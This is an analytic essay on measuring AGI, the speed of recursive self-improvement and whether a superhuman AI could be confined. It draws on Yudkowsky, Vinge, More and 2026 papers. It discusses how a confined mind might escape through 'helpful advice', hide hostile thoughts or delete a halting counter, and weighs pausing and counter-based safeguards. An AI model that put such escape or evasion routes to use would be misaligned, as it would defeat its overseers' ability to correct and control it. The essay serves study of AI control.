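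Each ability has a maximum score, so a machine earns no extra points for mathematics far above the human level. This avoids Finney's question about how to mark the axis above the human range, and it prevents a machine from reaching 100 on arithmetic alone. A perfect score corresponds to Yudkowsky's first meaning of "human-equivalent", in which the machine has every human ability. By his argument, such a machine would already be transhuman. A machine whose speed compensates for missing abilities might do as much useful work as a person without ever scoring 100.

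The profile also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's assumption that a machine mind automatically gets speed and precision. GPT-5 could read, write and do simple sums quickly, but it scored zero on the other seven speed tests, including reaction time. It also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Charpentier was right that an artificial network could make its own mistakes even when running on precise hardware.

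People often work around such weaknesses by connecting a model to a search engine, so that it doesn't have to rely on its memory for facts, or by giving it a very long document to make up for its inability to store new information. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. But a workaround that succeeds at a dangerous task matters as much to a planner as a natural ability.

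These scores are for GPT-5. Astra has no official score, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only the two older models. GPT-5's zero for discovering unstated rules probably doesn't reflect what current systems can do, because Astra did so well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a closely related ability.

### What the total hides

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total "could be misleading". An AI could score 90 with a zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the profile with the total.

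Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the problem is the ordinary average, which allows strength in one ability to make up for a complete lack of another. He replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each *s* is a score as a percentage of full marks, *n* is the number of abilities, and *p* controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. An AI that scores 50 on both of two abilities averages 50 by all three methods, but one that scores 90 and 10 has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

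Fourati averages M(p) over *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 percent to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 percent to 24 percent. His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total. He calls the result an area under a curve, but his curve plots M(p) against *p*, whereas Brown's plotted the level of each ability.

His criticism is sound, but the new number depends on another arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number is a millionth of full marks, GPT-5's published profile has a geometric mean of about 15 percent. A thousandth would give 31 percent, and a trillionth 4 percent. Fourati also observes that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, where two versions scored about 18 and 10 percent. This is weak support, because a test of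 one kind of reasoning can't confirm a measure of ten abilities.

The comparison is more useful for showing what could happen when a gap closes. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its score for long-term memory storage, which rises from 0 to 30 percent. On the published profile, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean would rise from about 15 to 54. If abilities depend on one another, as he argues, one modest improvement could make a machine much more capable while barely changing its official total.

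The weights within each ability create a different problem for safety. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as skill with a computer mouse, and the quality of the AI's spoken voice is worth three. These weights may suit a test of how closely a machine resembles an educated adult, but someone worried about losing control of the machine would care much more about its planning than its voice.

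*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can declare success by picking the tests that a system happens to pass. But the paper objects that the definition does not specify whether performing well in response to prompts is enough. An AI that answers every question correctly might still be unable to pursue a goal on its own, and it would need different precautions from one that could.

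Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several kinds of dangerous AI, including AI that can create a pandemic pathogen, attack critical infrastructure through computer networks, or keep itself running and defend its existence. They write that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A machine could therefore be able to shut down a power grid while still scoring zero for remembering yesterday's conversation, so its makers should not assume it is safe because its total score is only 57.

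## Is there time between human level and superintelligence to correct a mistake?

An AI's builders can repair a fault in its goals if they notice it while they can still change the machine. How long they have after the AI reaches human level depends on how fast it improves from there. Max More accepted the idea of human-level AI but doubted that it would jump immediately to superintelligence, so he expected the builders to have plenty of time. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, he wrote that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

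More's main reason was that people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet produced anything smarter. Even cognitive scientists, who study the mind, haven't made themselves smarter. An AI that only thought faster would have more time to work on the problem, but a research community already gains time by dividing up the work. He thought extra speed would make little difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

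More, who predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", also expected a second delay, between the arrival of a superintelligence and any great change in the world. The machine would need money, the cooperation of slower people and the results of experiments.

The second delay is less useful than the first for correcting a mistake. While the AI is roughly as capable as its builders, they can examine and change it. Once it is far more capable than they are, extra time helps only if they can still find the fault and the AI can't stop them from fixing it.

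Hanson thought timing was the essential point in dispute. He wrote that most people would accept that machines could transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge acknowledged that the change might be slower. Hanson replied that this made Vinge sound reasonable but was no substitute for an analysis. Yudkowsky's answer to More came closest to providing that analysis.

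### A stall and then a snap

Yudkowsky described a self-improving program, or seed AI, by three quantities. Power is the raw computing capacity available to it. Efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence is the result, and it includes skill at improving code. The three interact in a loop:

1. The AI uses its intelligence to improve its own code.
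2. The better code is more efficient.
3. Higher efficiency gives the AI more intelligence on the same hardware.
4. The AI returns to its code with more intelligence than before.

Computing power stays nearly fixed at first, because better hardware takes months to arrive. It becomes part of the self-improvement loop only when the AI is clever enough to improve computers or manufacturing.

Some simple arithmetic shows when the loop keeps going. Suppose the first round adds one point of intelligence, and every later round adds *r* times as much as the round before:

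total gain = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If *r* is 0.5, the gains approach a total of 2 points. If it is 0.9, they approach 10. If it is 1.2, they reach about 26 points after ten rounds and 187 after twenty, and they have no upper limit. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky calls the point where each gain produces an equal or larger one the "Transcend Point". He says that the AI stalls when its gains in efficiency are close to zero, but progress also runs out when *r* is 0.9, even though each round is nearly as productive as the one before.

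Yudkowsky expected *r* to change as the AI improved. A young seed AI could speed up its existing procedures, but would eventually run out of things to speed up. To invent new abilities, it would have to understand its own architecture, meaning how its parts work together. He pointed to Lenat's program Eurisko, whose acknowledged weakness was that it couldn't program new domains for itself. He therefore predicted a long stall, then a "sharp snap upwards" once the AI understood its own architecture.

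He thought the snap would start below the human level because an AI could understand a program's architecture without being able to hold a conversation or run a business. By the time its other abilities reached the human range, it would already be improving fast, so its builders might never have a human-level machine to study. An alarm set for the point where the AI's total ability equalled a person's, on a scale like Brown's, would go off in the middle of the snap.

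Spare hardware could make the jump in intelligence larger. Yudkowsky imagined that the first seed AI might be so inefficient that it needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain to be barely conscious. If it then made its code a hundred times more efficient, it could maintain its original intelligence on 1 percent of the hardware and use the rest to become smarter. In this scenario, the harder it was to get the first version running, the more intelligent the AI could become once it improved its code.

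Two parts of this argument are weak. One is the claim that architecture is the last obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that he attached "no great force" to it and called it a guess. Hanson, in a message that Finney and colleagues reprint, objected that Yudkowsky was counting on a few big wins, whereas AI's progress so far suggested that it needed many little insights, accumulated over years of reading and experience. Another list member, John Clark, asked what would happen if machines found those insights astronomically faster. Hanson agreed that they would be faster, all else being equal, but said the dispute was over how much faster and whether all else really was equal.

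The other weakness is that *r* doesn't measure time. Twenty rounds of improvement take less than a day if each takes the AI an hour, but five years if each requires a three-month experiment. So Yudkowsky could have been right about the stall and the snap even if More was also right that people would have years to respond.

### Might progress stop at the human level?

Yudkowsky also gave the best argument for More's view. He observed that all people have about the same level of intelligence. This could be a coincidence, or it could mark a general bottleneck where minds of any kind find it hard to go further. Anyone who had to guess where AIs would suddenly halt could reasonably choose "the same place as all the other sentients".

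He then gave reasons to doubt it. Genes and growing neurons, not a person's intelligence, wire the brain, by a process far simpler than human thought. So people have never been through the loop he described, and their shared level of ability can't show where it would stop. This also weakens, but doesn't refute, More's point about cognitive scientists, who can't edit their own neurons. An AI with only a human understanding of minds might read every line of its own code and still not know how to write a better mind.

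*Singularity Analysis* adds an argument from biology. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so natural selection stops enlarging it when the energy needed for more neurons outweighs their benefit. A computer doesn't have to find food, so the human level may reflect a limit on calories rather than on intelligence. Yudkowsky also thought that extra neurons would easily make people smarter, but he relied on evidence he had "personally witnessed" and admitted would be difficult to prove. A simpler objection to the bottleneck is that people resemble each other because they belong to one species with recent common ancestors, so six billion similar minds are closer to one observation than to six billion independent ones.

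Yudkowsky allowed one exception, an AI that matches a person's total ability with a tenth of a brain's computing power. Its code would already be very efficient, so it would have no waste to remove and no spare hardware to expand into. It might need "two or three additional doublings of power" before breaking through. He added, "I think ten years is the upper limit."

He didn't derive that figure. If computing power doubles every two years, as the Extropian FAQ assumed, three doublings take six years, and five take ten years and multiply the power by 32. That would be enough if the AI lacked only hardware, but if it lacked an idea, the stall could last longer. Ten years would still give builders far more time to find mistakes than the hours or weeks he later told them to plan for.

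He also considered that progress might stall somewhat above the human level, where machines might have gigantic, very fast minds but "basically human smartness and personality". He rated this only slightly plausible, but his objection was mostly to its use in fiction. He thought novelists wrote about such beings because they couldn't imagine anything more interesting, which may be a fair criticism of the novels but isn't evidence about machines.

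### Finney's search problem

On 11 September, Finney gave a different reason to expect slow progress. Intelligence might be "just a matter of searching through a solution space", with smarter people searching more efficiently. If so, machines could pass the level of human genius but would soon meet problems that grow exponentially, so ten times the computing power would bring only a modest improvement.

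Suppose a planner has ten options at every step and examines every possible sequence of choices. To look *d* steps ahead, it must examine 10ᵈ sequences, so if it can examine ten billion, it can look ten steps ahead. Looking eleven steps ahead would take ten times as much computing power, and looking twenty steps ahead would take ten billion times as much. Returns like these could easily pull *r* below 1 in a self-improving AI.

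Yudkowsky replied the next day that this was a "Basic upper limit", an entry on his list of reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world recognizable. He had marked that entry as not plausible. He added that quantum computing, at least in theory, should be able to handle exponential search problems. This was too optimistic. The computer scientist Lov Grover had shown in 1996 that a quantum computer can search *n* possibilities in about √n operations, and no quantum method does much better when the search has no structure to exploit. The planner could then see twenty steps ahead instead of ten, and each further tenfold increase in power would add two steps instead of one, so the computing power needed would still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

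Searching fewer options is a better way around the problem. A planner that can immediately tell which three of the ten options deserve attention will see about 21 steps ahead instead of 10, with the same ten billion sequences and no new hardware. Yudkowsky had made a related point in his essay, that a mind that has heard only a hundred words but has formed the concept of a letter has an advantage over six billion people who know a trillion words and haven't. Finney's argument already allows for such gains, because he says that smarter people search more efficiently, but he expected the gains to run out not far above human genius. Neither man had any way to tell where they would run out.

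Even a modest lead can matter in a contest. A chess player who reliably sees two moves further than his opponent will usually win. If Finney was right, builders might still face a machine that could plan better than they could, but it would probably have gained that lead slowly enough for them to notice.

Finney also asked what a self-improving machine is supposed to get better *at*. Each generation would design a successor that differed from it and that it only partly understood. If one machine "developed a hobby", all the later ones might end up pursuing something like a superhuman talent for anagrams. Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time, and that each module would have a simple test, such as speed, search depth or whether a new chess module could beat Deep Blue.

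Tests like these can show that a module works better, but not that the whole machine still has the same goals. As a precaution, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI leave its goal system alone "at least at first". Once it passed human intelligence, he wrote, "we'll just have to rely on it not to make such dumb mistakes". He therefore had no plan for correcting its goals after that point.

On 15 September, also in the messages from Finney and colleagues, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that the Singularity would never happen because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Slower routes, through enhanced people or the gradual merging of people and machines into one large system, tied for third.

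### Planning for the fast case

In 1998 a short interval between human level and superintelligence alarmed Yudkowsky less than it later would, because he expected a superintelligence to replace any arbitrary goals its programmers had given it with rational ones. A mistake in the original goals would therefore probably not last, though he allowed that the rational goals might not include keeping people alive. By June 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he held the builders responsible for the outcome and wrote that any work on making an AI benevolent must happen before it becomes transhuman.

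The book avoids having to settle the dispute with More. Yudkowsky compares building a safe AI to building a toll bridge. The person forecasting revenue is being cautious if he assumes half the expected traffic. The engineer is being cautious if she assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. In the same way, a cautious forecaster assumes that AI will improve slowly, and a cautious builder assumes that it will improve fast. The book sets the two kinds of caution side by side:

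| Subject | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and dependent on human help or real-world trials | Rapid and self-directed |
| What can start a takeoff | An AI near the human level | A self-modifying system without general intelligence |
| Speed | Months or years to transhumanity | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Changes that the AI's benevolence must survive | Minor | Drastic |
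| Balance of power | The AI must cooperate with people to succeed | The AI has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | No unrecoverable error on the way to transhumanity |

The middle column is close to More's position. Yudkowsky could grant that More might be right about every line and still tell builders to prepare for the right-hand column, as an engineer prepares for trucks that may never come. The contrast in speed is even greater than it looks, because the slow entry ends at transhumanity and the fast one at superintelligence. Builders should also assume, according to a second list, that the AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried, which would make a mistake harder to notice.

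The last line of the table allows for programmer errors, which Yudkowsky thought nearly certain, so the AI had to be able to recover from them. An unrecoverable error is one that leaves the AI unable to recognize or accept a correction. To make recovery possible, he wanted the AI to treat its stated goals as possibly wrong and its programmers' words as evidence about the right ones. He gives the example of a programmer who types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. An AI that models what she meant to type can learn from the correction, and later from corrections to her reasoning, whereas an AI that identifies good behaviour with the keystrokes has no way to represent the mistake.

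This kind of outside help has a limit, which Yudkowsky calls the "Bayesian Boundary". An AI that understands its programmers well enough can predict everything they might tell it, so hearing them say it adds almost nothing. A message the AI already expects with 99.9 percent confidence carries about a thousandth of a bit of information. Beyond this point the AI must act on what its programmers would have said for good reasons, and if it doesn't want to, they can't teach it to by talking.

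Preparing for a fast takeoff can leave builders unprepared for a slow one. Yudkowsky argues that an AI which stays benevolent with nanotechnology will probably also be safe directing traffic, just as a minivan can cross a bridge designed for tanks. But his design relies on the AI's intelligence to work out what benevolence requires, and a superintelligence should be better at this than a less intelligent machine. In a slow takeoff, an AI might spend years clever enough to do serious harm but not clever enough to understand what its makers wanted, so builders need to prepare for that case separately.

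### A one-in-a-thousand chance

The book also gives a numerical reason to plan for the fast case. A traffic-control AI holds the lives of "a few million drivers and pedestrians", while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions. Yudkowsky says that, on a strictly arithmetical view, a 0.1 percent chance of the second should weigh as much as a certainty of the first. With six billion people alive in 2001, the calculation is:

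- 0.001 × 6,000,000,000 = 6,000,000 expected deaths from the powerful AI
- 1 × 6,000,000 = 6,000,000 expected deaths from the traffic AI, if "a few million" is taken as six million

The result assumes, among other things, that a small chance of killing everybody is exactly as bad as the certain deaths of a proportional number of people. Someone who cares about future generations will think the risk is worse than that, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Someone who thinks it reasonable to ignore very small chances will give the risk less weight.

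The 0.1 percent is also only an illustration, and Yudkowsky cites no evidence for it. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected deaths would fall to 6,000, and the traffic system would deserve far more attention than the powerful AI. He compares the largest possible loss in each case, but a faulty traffic system would be unlikely to kill every driver in the city. If it killed one in a thousand, the powerful AI would matter as much as the traffic system even if the chance were one in a million.

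Finally, the calculation compares dangers, but builders have to choose what kind of work to do. If nothing they did beforehand could make a fast takeoff safe, its enormous stakes would be no reason to prepare for it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that one can always assume conditions so bad that no solution exists, but he argues that preparing for bad conditions may be less of a burden than it seems.

He adds that he isn't a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, and he concludes only that builders should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities. None of these objections refutes that conclusion. He didn't need the argument himself, since he considered a very rapid takeoff the most likely outcome. It is more useful for persuading someone like More, who thinks a rapid takeoff is unlikely but can't rule it out.

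### In case of Singularity, break glass

In the same book, Yudkowsky worries that a takeoff could start before the AI's builders are ready. An AI can start one when it has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, however little it has learned about benevolence. An AI that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else could therefore begin a takeoff while still far below human level by most definitions. Delay could make this worse, because faster computers would let a less mature program take off.

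He calls an AI "Singularity-safed" if a sudden hard takeoff would not automatically mean catastrophe. The book's glossary describes three kinds:

- A mature AI understands benevolence well enough that greater intelligence would probably let it finish the work without further help.
- A young AI has an instruction, which it accepts as one of its own goals, to slow down and ask for directions if a takeoff begins.
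- A primitive self-improving program has a mechanism that saves its state and halts it if improvement suddenly speeds up.

The last two are forms of what Yudkowsky calls "controlled ascent", a temporary pause in which the programmers catch up with the machine. He wanted every self-improving program to have at least the halting mechanism, and cited Lenat's Eurisko as a warning. Before the first atomic test, physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They reportedly put the chance at three in a million, and three of them wrote a paper showing that it couldn't happen. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody made a similar check before Lenat first switched on Eurisko, and the only safeguard was that a takeoff was in fact impossible.

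The mechanism is a counter. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, and its programmers approve each day's changes before they go home. The counter records improvements that nobody has approved yet:

| Unapproved improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The program sends the programmers an early alert |
| 50,000 | It stops improving itself but stays awake |
| 51,000 | It saves its state and shuts down |
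| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down |

The programmers can take a two-week holiday without halting the program, since fourteen ordinary days add 14,000 improvements, enough to trigger the early alert but far fewer than the 50,000 that halt it. Yudkowsky insisted that the program check the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. A calculation supports him. If the program starts at its normal rate and doubles it every hour, it reaches 50,000 after a little more than ten hours, or by morning if the programmers left at nine in the evening. It then makes the next 1,000 improvements, which would normally take a day, in about a minute and a half. In a takeoff, the gap between stopping and shutting down would therefore be far too short for a person to intervene.

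Yudkowsky listed several ways the counter could fail. It counts improvements regardless of quality, so it would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few brilliant ones. The AI might become generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements. It might also mistake the counter in its code for a bug and delete it. He claimed only that the counter would provide 90 percent of the possible benefit for 10 percent of the effort, and he gave no data for those percentages.

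He thought the pause has to make sense to an AI that can read all its own code, because he assumed that nobody can constrain such a machine by force. The AI improves itself because it expects to become more benevolent, and it is willing to pause because its programmers persuade it that too much change without their guidance could make it less so. Past 50,000 unapproved changes, the value it places on further growth falls from, say, +1,000 to −100, and past 51,000 to −10,000, so it stops.

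Controlled ascent works only if the AI already believes it could be mistaken and wants its programmers to correct it. It therefore gives the builders more time to finish a nearly sound design, but wouldn't fix one that was wrong from the start. Yudkowsky also thought it couldn't continue indefinitely, because no sensible set of goals would justify a permanent delay. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

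### Evidence from 2026

Researchers can now estimate some of the quantities that More and Yudkowsky had to guess. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with nearly the same parts as Yudkowsky's. Training compute corresponds to his "power", and AI capabilities correspond to his "intelligence". Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing is needed to train an AI model to a given level. By one measure, it improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

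They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified notation, the condition is:

s + (a × b) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. *b* is how much capabilities rise when algorithms become more efficient, and *a* is how much the pace of algorithmic improvement rises when capabilities do. Their product measures the strength of the feedback loop through AI. *s* measures whether past improvements make the next ones easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find.

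With invented values of 0.4 for *s*, 0.8 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the total is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *a* rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates. Progress below the threshold continues at a declining percentage rate, so machines could still pass the human level without an explosion. In the series with *r* below 1, by contrast, progress stops at a ceiling.

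Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, while a 15 percent gain would multiply it by about four. They conclude that this feedback from AI to AI research is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but that it has been strengthening and could cross the threshold soon. They base the 9 percent on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they describe the uncertainty in both the data and the model as vast.

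Their model supports More on one important point, since even AI that could do all the work of human researchers would not guarantee an explosion. It might still run short of data or of computing power for experiments. The model also allows for Yudkowsky's snap. The elasticities can change, so progress could accelerate for a while and then slow when it met a new bottleneck.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a compatible result in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Testing for a doubling is different from testing for self-sustaining acceleration, because AI could double the pace of research once and then add nothing more, or it could start a self-sustaining acceleration that had not yet doubled the pace.

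*From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) also sets a demanding standard. It counts a gain as recursive when one system helps to build another that needs less work to achieve a similar improvement, or achieves a bigger one with the same resources. For recursive self-improvement, such gains must continue along a sequence of systems, so a single model that helps to build a better one isn't enough. According to the paper, improvements can also come faster even as each takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results. A laboratory that ran thousands of AI researchers at once could therefore move very quickly without meeting the paper's standard.

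How long builders have to correct a mistake depends on how fast AI improves in calendar time. AI made rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 between the spring and September of 2026, even though Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the self-improvement loop was still too weak to sustain itself. Yudkowsky's counter would not necessarily have stopped development at that pace, because it responds to changes that nobody has approved. Programmers who approved each day's work could pass the human level without setting it off.

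## Can a mind above the threshold be confined?

Yudkowsky's counter stops a self-improving program only if the program is willing to stop, whereas confinement is meant for one that isn't. Its keepers limit its access to the outside world so that it can affect only what they allow, which they hope will keep them safe even if its goals are bad. Whether this could work on a mind above the human level depends on which ability puts it above that level and whether that ability would help it get past the barrier.

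### Vinge's case and Drexler's

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences would arrive soon and threaten the established order, but according to Vinge, he thought people could lock these machines up or bind them with rules, then safely study and use what they produced.

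This is Vinge's paraphrase. He doesn't quote Drexler, and he cites *Engines of Creation* as a whole, without a page number. In a revised text of the essay, Vinge leaves rules out of the sentence about Drexler and writes only that we can "confine such transhuman devices". Rules then appear as "another approach", which he no longer connects with Drexler. (Both versions contain the phrase "transhuman devices", so Vinge was already applying the word to machines in 1993, five years before Yudkowsky announced "Coding a Transhuman AI".)

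Vinge argued that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", whether it is physical or consists of rules built into the machine's mind. For physical confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that within a few years, as they experienced time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Built-in rules would be like the laws that forbid Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to harm people. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

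The first argument is that the barrier would fail. The second is that people won't use the barrier, even though it might hold. This second argument applies even without superintelligence, because a company could lose business to a less cautious rival when both sell machines far below the human level. Whether the prediction is right depends on how much the safeguards reduce the machines' ability, and on whether the cautious company has enough of a lead to accept that reduction.

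Vinge described Drexler's proposal as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". Good had hoped the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This is circular as a plan for confinement, because the keepers would have to trust the machine before they could trust its advice about confining it. In Drexler's version, people examine the results before using them, which works only if they can check advice they could not have produced themselves.

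### Nineteen thousand years in a week

If a confined mind runs a million times faster than its keepers, one outside week gives it a million weeks, or about 19,000 years. Vinge's argument that it could escape requires only "a period of years" of the mind's own time. If that means five years, they pass in about two minutes and forty seconds of outside time, when the keepers might still be reading the mind's first message. Vinge expected a merely faster mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but this would come far too late to protect anyone.

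But thinking faster doesn't make information arrive any sooner. If a keeper types 40 words a minute, the prisoner waits 17 days for each word. If the keeper stops for ten minutes to consider an answer, the prisoner waits 19 years. It would spend nearly all of its extra time thinking about what it already knew. How much a mind could work out from so little information is uncertain, and knowing its clock speed isn't enough to determine that.

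Vinge's example may understate this problem, because the prisoner is "yourself", an adult who already knows a lot about houses, masters and how people respond to advice. A machine might start out knowing much less about people, but its builders would have good reason to teach it more, since it can't give useful advice about a world it knows nothing about.

The example also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, as most people would. Vinge's assumption is fair even though a machine might not care, because a machine with no interest in leaving doesn't test the barrier.

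### If the keepers control the clock

The masters in Vinge's example think slowly and never interrupt the prisoner, but people who run a computer program can usually stop it. Suppose the computer runs the program for one second, which gives it 11.6 days of thought, and then stops it automatically. While it is stopped, a hundred people study what it has written, with staff on duty day and night.

| Pause after each second of running | Machine's average speed compared with a person | Combined thought by the hundred keepers |
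|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 278 times | 4.2 days |
| 1 day | 11.6 times | 100 days |
| 1 week | 1.7 times | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 0.4 times | 8.2 years |

With a pause of one day, the keepers together do more than eight times as much thinking as the machine, which still works nearly twelve times as fast as a person. Some problems can't be divided up, so a hundred people thinking for a day can't always do what one person could do in a hundred days, but the keepers can extend the pause if they need more time. If they also return the machine to an earlier saved state between sessions, so that it forgets the previous one, it never has more than 11.6 days to think about anything, whereas Vinge's argument requires years.

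The stop has to be automatic, because a person who takes half a second to press a button gives the machine almost six more days to think. Yudkowsky's plan for a controlled ascent relied on a counter instead of an alert programmer for the same reason.

A machine that pauses for a day after every second of running does about one eighty-six-thousandth of the work of one that never pauses. Vinge applied his argument from competition only to rules, but it applies at least as well to pauses. Once the keepers control when the machine runs, his case against confining a merely faster mind depends more on how their rivals will act than on the machine's abilities.

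Limiting the machine's messages works differently, because its keepers can decide in advance how to respond to each possible message if there are few enough. A single yes-or-no answer requires only two plans. Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations, which a patient team could still go through. A hundred have about 10³⁰, and a page of ordinary text has far more possible versions than that, so the keepers can only judge the page after they receive it.

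A one-word answer can still do harm if the keepers ask a question where one of the possible answers would lead them to do something disastrous. They can avoid this by only asking the machine to choose between options they have already found safe. It can then tell them which of two safe bridge designs will last longer, but it can't suggest a third, and new ideas are much of what people want from a superintelligence.

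Drexler's position is strongest for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A fast machine might spend a thousand years finding the factors of an enormous number, and its keepers could confirm the result by multiplying. If the machine writes a mathematical proof in a suitable form, a simple program can check it line by line. In these cases the keepers can be far less clever than the machine. A new drug or an economic plan is harder to examine, because a successful trial can miss a harmful side effect. Vinge's "helpful advice" is of this sort, since it does help but the masters overlook its other effect.

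Extra time also helps the keepers less if the machine thinks better as well as faster. Keepers who wouldn't find the flaw in a plan after a hundred years of study gain nothing from another month. Speed was enough for Vinge's purpose, but pausing the machine removes that advantage more completely than any other. His argument would have been stronger against keepers who can pause the machine if he had assumed a qualitatively better mind.

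### An assumption for designers

Near the start of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky predicts that any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false may work very well for a while but "will fail utterly in the long term". He also tells designers to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI, an assumption he calls "conservative".

The prediction depends on the AI continuing to improve. Suppose a safeguard works on any AI that scores below 150 on some scale, and an AI starts at 100. If it improves by 10 percent a month, it passes 150 in the fifth month. If it improves by 1 percent a month, it takes almost three and a half years. If it levels off at 140, the safeguard never fails for this reason. Yudkowsky meant "Friendly AI" to cover every AI capable of making real-world plans, including those far beyond that limit, so no safeguard with an upper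 limit could satisfy him. Max More thought enormous improvements might take decades or centuries, so he could have accepted the prediction and still considered such a safeguard well worth having.

The assumption about force is a design assumption, like a bridge engineer's assumption about fifteen-ton trucks. A laboratory that confines an AI for a year hasn't refuted it, just as a week of light traffic wouldn't show that the engineer was wrong to plan for trucks. Because it is an assumption made for design, it also isn't evidence that confinement will fail. A good objection would have to show that the assumption leads to worse designs.

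Doubts about confinement could lead to worse designs if builders took them as a reason to leave out the barrier. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that an AI has dangerous goals, and that a barrier would stop half of the AIs that do. The barrier cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5. But if the builders rely on the barrier and take less care over the goals, and the chance of dangerous goals rises to 20 percent, the risk is 10 percent again. Builders get the full benefit if they design the goals as though there were no barrier, and then build one anyway. Yudkowsky did something similar when he recommended a halting mechanism for every self-improving program even though he didn't expect it to be reliable.

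Two more of the assumptions Yudkowsky lists as conservative bear on confinement. One is that an AI understands its own goal system and can rewrite it however it likes. A rule of the kind Vinge discussed would then restrain the AI only as long as the AI wanted to keep it. Vinge objected that safe rules would reduce the machine's ability too much, but on Yudkowsky's assumption they might not restrain it at all.

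The other is that a single unfriendly AI, "possibly among millions", can do severe damage to humanity. This makes confinement harder for an industry than for one laboratory. If a thousand laboratories each have a barrier with a 99.9 percent chance of holding, and the barriers fail independently, the chance that all hold is about 37 percent.

Yudkowsky also expected confinement to be hopeless. After the fast takeoff he predicted, the first self-modifying transhuman AI would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He therefore looked for safety in what the AI would choose to do. He argued that an AI might have such power without ruling people or ever using it in a way anyone would mind. People try to keep one another from gaining too much power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and an AI need not have that tendency.

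Perhaps an AI need not have dangerous motives, but its builders would have to know that theirs doesn't. Yudkowsky himself thought programmers were almost certain to make errors. Even if the AI's motives matter most in the end, there is a reason to confine it while people are still looking for those errors.

### The argument in steps

A year later he tied the question of confinement directly to the threshold. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker allows that sealed hardware "might work" for a dumber-than-human AI, but says that it would fail with a transhuman one however good the security was, because "Humans are not secure." This reasoning and Vinge's have the same form:

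1. The mind exceeds its keepers in some ability.
2. That ability decides whether the barrier holds.
3. So the barrier fails.

The conclusion follows only if "decides" means that whichever side has more of the ability wins. If the ability merely helps, the size of the lead also matters, and so does the advantage that the barrier gives the keepers. A chess master can give up her queen at the start and still beat a beginner, but with only her king left she can't checkmate anyone, however well she plays. A machine that can't affect the outside world at all is in a similar position, but it is also useless. When the keepers act on its results, they give it some influence over the outside world.

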